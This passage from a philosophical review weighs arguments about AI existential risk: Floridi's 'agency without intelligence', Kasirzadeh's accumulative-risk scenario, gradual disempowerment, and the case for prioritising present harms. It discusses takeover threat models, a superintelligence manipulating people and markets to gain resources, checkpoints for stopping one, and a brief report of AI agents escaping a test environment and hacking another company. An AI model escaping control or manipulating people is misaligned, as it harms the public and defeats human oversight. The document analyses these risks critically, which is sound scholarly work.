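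Floridi has a better version of the argument, which he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, and progress at one kind of task may not bring AI close to general ability. This was a strong point in 2015, when Floridi's example was a car that could park itself. It is weaker against language models, because the same model can write software, explain a joke and suggest a diagnosis.

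A colleague told Floridi that people should take the singularity seriously because they had once wrongly thought flight was impossible. Floridi objected that the same reasoning would apply to immortality or anything else. He is right that one surprise doesn't make another likely, but past mistakes are a reason to be wary of confident denials. Simeone quotes an example from Stuart Russell. The physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy, and Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

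Floridi collects failed forecasts himself. One is by Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, who promised to eat his words if the internet didn't collapse in 1996. The next year he blended his article and drank it. Such failures are a reason to distrust people who give a date for superintelligence, and also to distrust Floridi's own forecast of "not now, not never", although he adds that this is to the best of our knowledge.

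Floridi regards superintelligence as a rich-world worry. He considers it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios when, according to UNICEF and the World Health Organization in 2019, 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation. These harms are certain and people know how to prevent them, which is a good reason to give them high priority. But the wealth of the people who worry about a danger has no bearing on whether it is real. Rich countries pay for most of the search for dangerous asteroids, for example, though an impact would harm poor countries too.

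The comparison would also count against work on copyright, which doesn't bring anyone clean water either. Yet *Esto no es inteligencia* (Floridi, 2026), the Spanish edition of a book he published in Italian in 2025, lists copyright among the most urgent new problems that AI raises. To show that worry about superintelligence is a harmful distraction, Floridi would need evidence that it takes money or attention away from more useful work.

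### Agency without intelligence

Floridi instead thinks of AI as a new kind of agency. If you visited him at home and found clean dishes on the table, you couldn't tell whether he had washed them by hand or used the dishwasher, even though the two methods work quite differently. Likewise, a poem from a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot wrote it as a poet would.

In the 2024 interview, Floridi used a jigsaw puzzle to explain how a machine can succeed without understanding. The puzzle has 5,000 pieces and shows Copacabana beach. A person looks at the picture and works out that a blue piece must be sea or sky. A machine can turn all the pieces over and fit the blank backs together by shape. Anyone who sees the finished puzzle may assume that the machine recognized the beach, because that is how a person would have done it.

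Floridi requires an agent to interact with its surroundings, learn from what happens, and change its own rules without outside control. A river carves a valley, but it isn't an agent in this sense because it doesn't learn from the result. AI systems can meet all three conditions, which puts them somewhere between rivers and people. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) traces these conditions to a 2004 paper by Floridi and Jeff Sanders, and points out that having a goal is not among them.

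Agents without understanding also need a suitable environment, so people adapt the world to the machine, which Floridi calls enveloping. To automate dishwashing, engineers built a box in which a simple mechanism could do the job, rather than a robot that stands at the sink. Driverless cars similarly depend on satellites and painted lines. In the online forum Syndicate's symposium on his 2023 book, Floridi uses chess and football to explain why AI does well in some areas and badly in others. The rules of chess determine every possible move, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, whereas the rules of football only forbid certain things, and players improvise the rest.

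Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply the idea to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. If asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then pick the battery as the more likely cause, as a mechanic would. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model produces probable sentences about car trouble, and it ends with the most likely cause because people usually do. They compare a model that beats people on a reasoning test to a student who has seen many worked solutions, and they expect the model to fail when a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist.

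Some critics think even "agency" is too strong a word for AI systems. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, describes ChatGPT as an expensive engineering exercise that firms constantly monitor and direct. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that agency requires intentions of one's own and a moment of conscious decision, and that calling software an agent diverts attention from the organizations responsible for it. These are good reasons to hold the companies accountable, but they don't reduce the systems' effects.

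### Can an agent without intelligence cause a catastrophe?

The dishwasher example shows that a machine can match a person's results without working as a person does. Floridi then concludes that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded", which doesn't follow. The machine that worked from the back of the jigsaw still solved it, and a deadly virus designed by a system without understanding would be just as deadly as one designed by a person.

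Bostrom's argument requires a system to be very good at achieving goals, whether or not it understands them. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of a recent lecture, presents Floridi's view that AI systems solve problems, shape outcomes and "carry significant consequences" without any understanding or intention. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* observes that Stuart Russell, who fears losing control of AI, also defines AI in terms of agency. So Floridi and his opponents agree on more than his talk of churches suggests.

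Floridi could answer that such systems have no purposes of their own. Montanucci (2026), in *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, a review of the Italian edition of Floridi's latest book, lists this among the differences Floridi sees between artificial and human agency. But Bostrom's mathematics machine has no purpose of its own either. It pursues a goal people gave it, in a way they never intended. A terrorist could also supply the goal. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes its account of AI agency as overlapping almost perfectly with Floridi's, and that account includes the possibility that a machine's actions come to conflict with human goals.

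Floridi's concept of enveloping gives him a better defence. In 2024 he pointed out that a chess program will keep playing while the building burns down. Taking over the world looks more like football than chess, because opponents improvise and there are no fixed moves to practise. If acting there requires understanding, a system without it will fail, however well it does on tests. METR's evidence partly fits this idea. AI has improved very quickly on software tasks with checkable answers, but in late 2026 it was still poor at designing useful evaluations.

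However, the protection shrinks as people envelop more of the world. Banks, power grids and laboratories already run on software, and AI agents from OpenAI have escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Floridi also warns about enveloping, but because he fears that a city that rebuilt its streets for driverless cars would push aside the people who live there. Rebuilding the streets this way would also give a harmful system more to act on.

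The dispute is therefore about whether machines without understanding will reach a limit before they can do catastrophic damage. Floridi has given reasons to think they don't understand, but he has done much less to show that the limit exists or where it is.

### What changed between 2015 and 2026

AI progress has weakened Floridi's forecasts more than his account of what AI is, though he did win one bet. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal for passing the Turing test at the Loebner Prize contest by July 2018, and none did. In the test, judges question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

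His later forecasts were less accurate. Floridi (2020), in *AI and Its New Winter*, predicted another slump in funding and interest. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later and ChatGPT in 2022, and a boom followed. In the 2022 article he called Tay, a chatbot that began praising Hitler and that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, "the state of AI today and for any realistically foreseeable future". He also wrote that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, which he considered a very low bar. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, he says readers may already be unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text, or soon will be.

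None of this refutes Floridi's thesis that AI is agency without intelligence. If a result can't reveal how a machine produced it, even an impressive result can't show that the machine understands. The thesis is therefore consistent with models finishing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Because it is compatible with almost any level of ability, it is also of limited use for judging how dangerous AI could be.

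Some of its supporting claims can be tested and could prove false, though. Experimenters can check whether models break down when a problem is changed in an unfamiliar way, and researchers who study the inside of models can look for internal models of the world. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that new approaches may make their analysis out of date. But they also write that adding a component for genuine reasoning "would only reinforce our point", since it would show that the language model lacked one. The safety concern, however, is about what the whole system can do, including any added components.

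Floridi has developed the thesis gradually. In 2015 he contrasted doing tasks well with thinking well. A 2019 article, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, calls AI "a reservoir of agency" for solving problems. The 2022 article says that agency and intelligence have separated for the first time in history. A 2023 paper, quoted by the philosopher van Lier, calls systems like ChatGPT "intelligence-free agents". His latest book makes artificial agency the centre of the theory. He hopes people will come to use "AI" as they use "horsepower", without looking for a horse in the engine.

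He has also come to describe AI in grander terms. In 2020 he wanted people to treat it as "a normal technology", neither a miracle nor a plague. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, he calls agency without intelligence a "miracle", in quotation marks, as great as creating intelligent beings would be. According to the introduction to his November 2026 interview, in Combate Racismo Ambiental's *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he defends the "surprising" change AI represents but still refuses to call it intelligence.

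Floridi's opinion of his opponents has become harsher. In 2015 he liked to believe that they sincerely felt the matter was urgent. By 2024 he was calling the people who promote the superintelligence story hypocrites with money to make from it. He cited Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and then started an AI company. Musk's behaviour does look inconsistent, but people's motives don't determine whether their claims are true. Motives also vary. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up his job at Anthropic to warn people. An AI company might also profit from telling customers that its products are harmless.

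Floridi has hardly changed his view on the likelihood of superintelligence. When asked in a 2024 interview whether generative AI had changed his mind, he said that the problem, by which he meant the hype, had become worse.

### Simeone's comparison

Simeone reads Bostrom and Floridi as storytellers. In her account, Bostrom writes about what is possible, including sudden and improbable events, while Floridi restricts himself to what is plausible. She compares this difference to an old dispute in geology over whether slow, steady processes or catastrophes explained the Earth's history. Floridi's flattening growth curve fits the first view, and Bostrom's scenario, in which humanity stops being the cleverest species within an hour or two, fits the second.

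She also borrows a distinction between spectacular and slow violence from Rob Nixon, a scholar of environmental literature. Spectacular violence is sudden and visible, like an explosion. Slow violence, such as pollution that harms a poor community over decades, is gradual, and people often don't recognize it as violence. Simeone classes Bostrom's AI takeover as spectacular violence and reads Floridi as calling attention to slow violence. Her examples are search engines that complete a query with a racial stereotype and language models that repeat prejudices from their training data. The victims are hard to identify, so they struggle to obtain compensation.

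Bostrom mostly wants to prevent harm, while Floridi wants to use AI to do good. Simeone warns that Bostrom's approach could neglect humanitarian needs and that Floridi's could neglect safety. She traces the contrast to the Renaissance, when some writers admired machines as products of human ingenuity and others distrusted them because their makers were fallible.

Simeone herself qualifies this contrast. She notes that Bostrom is also interested in slow change, since his case relies on AI's steady, incremental progress, and that both he and Floridi dislike science-fiction images of AI. Her claim that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom is unfair, since he tries to estimate probabilities. Floridi's list of neglected evils also includes war and terrorism, which are spectacular forms of violence.

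A close reading like Simeone's can show what each writer emphasizes and leaves out, and it suggests why a robot takeover makes a better headline than a biased search engine. It can't show which danger is greater, since a vividly described danger may be real and a slow harm may not be the most urgent. It also doesn't measure how readers respond to the texts. Simeone acknowledges another limit, which is that both philosophers represent a historically privileged, white, male and European perspective. She wants Indigenous, feminist and Global South writers to offer other accounts of the future.

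### What Floridi thinks people should fear

Floridi's 2015 title plays on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He writes that the real problem is H.A.L., "Humanity At Large". People may misuse AI, rely on it too much, or fail to use it where it would help. For example, a health service does harm if it rejects a useful diagnostic tool out of misplaced fear.

In November 2026 Floridi told an Italian news agency that there is a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. The headline of Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026) lists who controls what, data, and the environmental impact as what he thinks people should really fear. He worries about the electricity needed to run and cool data centres, and about the rare earths and large volumes of water used to make hardware. He also thinks AI could help protect the environment,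 and wants that to be one of its main purposes.

Many of the dangers in *Esto no es inteligencia* are familiar ones that AI makes worse. Systems that learn from prejudiced data repeat the prejudice, a problem Floridi calls BIBO, for "bias in, bias out". Companies and governments can combine scattered personal data into detailed profiles. Office workers may lose their jobs faster than they can learn new ones. Criminals can automate their search for weaknesses in software and write convincing personal messages to trick people into giving up passwords. In Ukraine and Gaza, armies have used AI to select targets, which can leave a person only seconds to decide and makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrongful killing.

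He is especially worried about what he calls hypersuasion, the use of AI to steer what people believe and choose by tailoring what each person sees. It can influence which film someone watches, which school they pick and how they vote. In Syndicate he adds that unelected people increasingly control the systems that structure political life. Citizens may end up living by rules built into software that they have never noticed or agreed to.

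## Sudden catastrophe and accumulated harm

Floridi thinks profiling, fraud and hypersuasion deserve the attention that superintelligence gets. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that such harms could build up to an existential catastrophe. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025. If she is right, the two camps are partly worried about the same thing.

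### Two causal pathways

In her terms, a decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's potential. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a computer is an example. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to absorb harm and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

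In the decisive case, all the harm starts with one misaligned superintelligence that can reach almost every system society depends on. Its gains reinforce each other, because more computing power makes it better at getting still more, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it.

In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local trouble. One group disrupts banks, another disrupts the news media, and the effects spread and make each other worse. Kasirzadeh takes this picture from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, which researchers also use to explain financial crises. She compares society to a glass under growing pressure, which holds until it suddenly shatters. The final collapse may therefore be just as quick as a takeover by a superintelligence. In her diagram, damage falls as society partly recovers from each blow, but rises overall.

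### The perfect storm

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved.

**Manipulation.** AI assistants learn how each person responds and keep adjusting their attempts at persuasion. Deepfakes fill the news. People who fall for one false story become easier targets for the next, until rational public debate is almost impossible.

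**Insecurity.** Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Forgeries become so good that people can no longer trust official documents or messages that seem to come from friends.

Democracies adopt the mass surveillance that people associate with authoritarian states. Citizens resist, so governments watch them more closely. People stop trusting institutions and start censoring themselves.

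**Economic destabilization.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have blocked the taxes that would have paid for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.

Constant monitoring infringes people's rights by ending privacy, and automated profiling does so by singling some people out for unfair treatment. Fear of speaking openly also weakens the debate that a democracy needs to correct the other problems.

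In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets, and people riot. After years of deepfakes, few people trust anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

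Some of this has evidence behind it, both from studies that Kasirzadeh cites and from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research for policymakers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* and The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard* both summarize that review.

| Link in the scenario | Evidence | Conjecture |
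|---|---|---|
| AI helps people carry out cyberattacks | Growing evidence that it already does (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources) | One attack blacks out three continents |
| Local failures spread through a power grid | Large blackouts in North America and Europe in 2003 | The damage lasts long enough to bring down governments |
| AI makes biological weapons easier to build | A company's drug-discovery software designed toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX | Small laboratories produce deadlier pathogens |
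| Surveillance leads to self-censorship | Qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe | The same happens in nearly every democracy |
| Automation destroys jobs | No overall effect on employment yet, but signs of lower demand for some early-career workers (The Safety Mag) | Nearly 40% of jobs disappear and few new ones replace them |
| Trading programs set each other off | Small trading errors have caused chains of automated responses | The resulting crash is beyond repair |
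| Deepfakes make recovery harder | No method reliably detects every fake | People reject help in an emergency |
| Civilization never recovers | None | The whole step |

The evidence is strongest for the early harms and lacking for the step that would make the catastrophe existential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from early harm to existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. Proof that AI helps hackers does little to show whether survivors could rebuild. Human extinction needs further explanation, because people live in many places and very different conditions, and some would probably adapt.

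Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world in weeks, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage from a worldwide shock would be permanent.

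The scenario's trigger also fits her hypothesis poorly. She hypothesizes that a weakened society could collapse after a modest disturbance, but an attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the attack. The engineered pathogens play no part in the ending. These are faults in the illustration, and other combinations of harms might support the hypothesis better. She acknowledges that researchers still need to simulate the process and find the dangerous thresholds.

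### When harms add up

Harms can continue for a very long time without building up, because people also repair damage. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, makes this easier to see. Let D be the amount of damage in a society, h the new damage each year, and r the share of existing damage that people repair each year. Then

D(next year) = (1 − r) × D(this year) + h

and D levels off at h/r. If h is 5 and r is 20%, the damage settles at 25. If collapse begins at 60, it never happens, however long the harms continue. But if r falls to 5%, the damage heads towards 100 and passes 60 in the 13th year, although the harm done each year is exactly the same.

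The danger depends heavily on whether accumulated harms also reduce people's ability to repair the damage. Kasirzadeh assumes that they do, which is easier to believe of some harms than of others. Disinformation and self-censorship make it harder to notice a problem and agree on a remedy. Computer Weekly's summary of the safety report mentions evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Biased hiring software can ruin careers, but it is hard to see how it would stop a country from repairing its power grid or holding an election. Mass unemployment is somewhere in between, because it would be much harder to reverse if workers lost their political influence along with their wages.

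### Losing influence while everything works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about that loss of influence. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well. It argues that they do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen them run any other way.

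In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and about 70% is consumer spending. People earn money because employers need their work, and businesses make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will probably lose customers to one that doesn't. Most people then lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces.

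Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. States that live mainly on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put any government in this position by letting it tax AI companies and use automated police to prevent an uprising. They apply the same reasoning to culture. A movement that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems spread its ideas.

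Harm can accumulate without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. For example, an executive might automate a department to keep up with competitors, and a minister might automate the army because a rival country has done so.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their work. If it later cuts the payments, they can't pressure it by threatening to strike.

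In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than today, but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little power in the states around them even though some of their art and traditions are thriving. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, which could lead to extinction.

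The change could start before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people assisted by AI. If the assisted workers are more productive but the AI's suggestions distort their choices, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it, according to the study.

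In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the systems people depend on break down and a final shock destroys them. GDP would collapse. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, those systems keep running without any need for a final shock. They may become far more productive, and GDP might soar, but they stop serving people. Deepfakes, fraud and biased software are essential to Kasirzadeh's argument, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system were secure and unbiased. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines both accounts into one pathway, "gradual loss of control". It bases its definition on Kasirzadeh's idea of weakened resilience, but its example, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to live, fits the account by Kulveit and colleagues much better.

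### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people as a group would keep their economic power, because the income would go to whoever owned the AI systems and the companies that use them. It therefore predicts an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Truthful AI systems that did what people wanted could warn presidents and chief executives that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to agree on a response. The essay guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

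Replying in the comments, Jan Kulveit points out that property is only worth something if a state enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objects that English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. The power also went to other people, which fits the essay's prediction better than Kulveit's.

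Power concentrated in a handful of owners could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove them. The objection is therefore mostly about who would end up in control.

A slow process should also give people time to respond, and the essay suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to study. This is a reasonable answer to Kasirzadeh's scenario, where the early harms are visible and unpleasant. It is less convincing for relative disempowerment, which may look like prosperity. People's means of resistance also weaken as the process continues. For example, a general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers.

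Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts portray people as far too passive, and that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. Jedlička thinks fear of a coming superintelligence could provoke enough opposition to change the course of AI before anyone builds one, a turning point he calls a "social singularity".

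Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who does allow for partial recoveries and has citizens resist surveillance, though their resistance only leads to more of it. His historical examples are also only partly reassuring, since he grants that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Conflict can also do damage, as the riots in the perfect storm do. He warns that societies have corrected their course in the past but may not manage it with machines cleverer than people. Still, he is right that a convincing forecast of permanent, worldwide loss has to explain why resistance would fail everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues point to automated policing, but they don't show that it would work in every country.

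### Can accumulation bring the camps together?

Kasirzadeh argues that people should stop treating social harms and existential risks as separate subjects. If deepfakes weaken society's ability to survive a crisis, fighting deepfakes also reduces existential risk. Her argument doesn't require a superintelligence, so Floridi could accept it without changing his mind about whether one is coming.

Kasirzadeh's argument settles less of the dispute than she hopes. People on Bostrom's side could agree that harms accumulate and still consider a takeover by a misaligned AI much more likely. The argument also gives people on Floridi's side a reason to care about present harms that they may not want. They think biased software matters because of what it does to its victims. If it mattered because it contributed slightly to a possible collapse, a grave injustice that made collapse no more likely would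 hardly count. Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications, so any priority based on existential risk would still leave out some present harms.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that today's AI can make other existential risks worse, in addition to the harm it does now. Disinformation, for example, might hamper the response to an engineered pandemic. This is similar to Ord's idea of a risk factor. The claim is more modest than the perfect storm and easier to defend, because the present harm doesn't have to destroy civilization by itself. But nobody has measured how large the effect is, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call for research on it.

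Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't require a catastrophe to be sudden. Kulveit and colleagues note that his 2002 paper already included a slow "whimper", in which evolution gradually erodes human values. Kasirzadeh's use of "existential" for a permanent collapse therefore fits the definition, but the term shouldn't extend to a harm merely because it might contribute to such a collapse.

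Loss of influence is a harder case. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control over the things they care about without controlling AI systems directly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. On Greaves's test, a world run by machines that reliably gave people good lives might lose little expected value, but someone who values self-government in itself could still call it a catastrophe.

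Some researchers now use "accumulative risk" more broadly. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to any risk that grows through repeated use of AI, and says that such risks deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". This usage treats them as separate from existential risks, so they can be taken seriously without evidence that they could end civilization.

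## The case for putting present harms first

Many researchers think the harms AI already causes should take priority over any risk of extinction. People often describe this as a choice between "near-term" and "long-term" problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that these labels mix together four questions: how advanced the AI causing the problem is (capabilities), how far into the future the effects reach (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty), and how many people it affects and how badly (extremity).

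The answers are all matters of degree. The four harms below and their placements are not Prunkl and Whittlestone's.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks someone out of their savings | Today's AI | Immediate | It already happens | Ruinous for one household at a time |
| Hiring software turns away qualified applicants from one ethnic group | Today's AI | Immediate, and possibly for generations | People understand the bias, but not how long the inequality will last | Many people's careers |
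| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Today's AI or somewhat better | Within months of release | Partly speculative | Up to billions of deaths |
| A misaligned superintelligence takes over | Far beyond today's AI | Permanent | Speculative and disputed | Everyone |

"Near-term" describes the fraud well, and "long-term" more or less describes the takeover, unless superintelligence arrives this decade. Neither label fits the other two cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect harms like the biased software, where today's systems could have lasting or irreversible effects, and they focus most of their own work on such harms.

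The labels also cause misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and useful it is to work on the problem now.

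People put present harms first for different reasons. Some are moral, such as a belief that the worst off have a special claim to help, and some are factual, such as an expectation that AI will improve slowly. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others.

### Present harms are certain

Four AI researchers make the argument from certainty in an essay for the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue roughly as follows:

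1. AI already contributes to surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, and researchers have documented these harms.
2. A rogue superintelligence could conceivably wipe out humanity, but this is extremely unlikely.
3. Governments, researchers and the public can deal with only a few problems at a time.
4. Extinction from AI should therefore not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

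They compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. They say societies don't set priorities this way. A large asteroid could end civilization, but governments spend relatively little on preventing impacts because they are so improbable.

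This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts an infinite or astronomical value on the future. But the deaths of everyone now alive are a finite loss, and they could rank above or below a familiar problem in an ordinary comparison of expected values. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that extinction is extremely unlikely.

Richards and colleagues defend that premise by arguing that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would be a checkpoint where people could stop. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably obtain money and resources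 by manipulating markets or public opinion. They see little promise in checkpoints that come after its creation. People have a better chance of stopping beforehand, and Swoboda and colleagues see the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to do so. Using a checkpoint also takes preparation, since somebody has to decide in advance what the warning signs are and who has the power to stop.

Häggström adds that an AI without robots could still act in the world by persuading people to help it. Richards and colleagues anticipate this objection and recommend fighting today's scams and misinformation. That would be worth doing anyway, but nobody knows whether the same defences would work against a much more capable manipulator.

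Certainty also separates present harms from existential risk less neatly than the argument implies. People who want to put present harms first often include mass unemployment caused by AI, which is a forecast, alongside harms that already happen, such as voice-cloning fraud. A strict preference for certain harms might also favour work that has nothing to do with AI. Thorstad observes that doubts about existential risk from AI make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, along with work on AI's immediate harms.

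### Do researchers defend their assumptions?

Bareis and colleagues examined whether academic papers give good reasons to expect an AI catastrophe. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned "rogue AI", or that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, removed duplicates to leave 188, and cut these to 110 after checking the abstracts. After closer reading, they dropped another 29 that were not in English or did not deal mainly with existential risk and AI's part in it. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

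Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Authors often moved from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining AGI or explaining how AI would lead to it. Many calculated probabilities or dates. One paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures seem more precise than the evidence justifies.

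Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. One exception is an earlier paper by Thorstad, which argues that growth in AI abilities will run into physical limits and a shortage of resources. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible outcomes that policymakers must prioritize.

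The review is good evidence that much of the journal literature was weakly argued, though it mostly uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and doesn't count the papers with each fault. It is weaker evidence about the best arguments. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every publication, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere. Many of the people they criticize also publish elsewhere, and the selection leaves out books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and reports such as Carlsmith's, which defend their premises at length.

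The review's search also ended too early to include METR's measurements of how quickly AI systems are improving, which began to appear in March 2025, or the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, which is largely about the economic and political conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. The review's conclusion about policy goes further than its findings, because a badly defended claim can still be true and because the review did not apply the same test to papers on present harms.

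### People know how to reduce them

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, so he didn't see how anyone could work on the problem productively. In this remark, which Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, he was assuming that people should put effort where it will achieve something and that nobody can yet do useful work on the dangers of superhuman AI. If both assumptions are right, and people do know how to reduce present harms, then those harms should come first.

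Richards and colleagues point out, for example, that organizations already train their staff to recognize fraudulent emails and could do the same for manipulation by AI. A regulator can't work out what to do by guessing at the tactics of a superintelligence. Marcus says none of the safety research funded by the people he calls "Doomers" has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres write in the abstract of their 2024 paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety.

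If they are right, that is a reason not to build AGI, and many people who fear extinction want to stop its development for much the same reason. The lack of a solution can also be a reason to start looking for one early, particularly if humanity might not recover from the first serious failure. Ng's comparison was more apt in 2015 than it is in 2026, because several companies are now trying to build such systems and researchers can study how existing models misbehave.

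The premise about present harms is also weaker than it looks, because people often know what would help but lack the power to make it happen. Among the responses to facial recognition and fake images, Richards and colleagues list the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of World Economic Forum recommendations. Both are calls to action, and neither can make a company or police force change what it does.

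Other critics say that society can deal with both kinds of danger by working on ordinary human failings. As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, AI threatens humanity only in combination with failings such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. People have good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, and doing so would also reduce existential risk. These critics therefore see little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

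Swoboda and colleagues agree that this approach would reduce many serious risks. But suppose several research groups publish results that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. If that counts as a human failing, so does almost any accident with technology, and the first premise becomes true but useless. Finding out which failings could lead to catastrophe still requires studying the catastrophes.

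### They fall on people with little power

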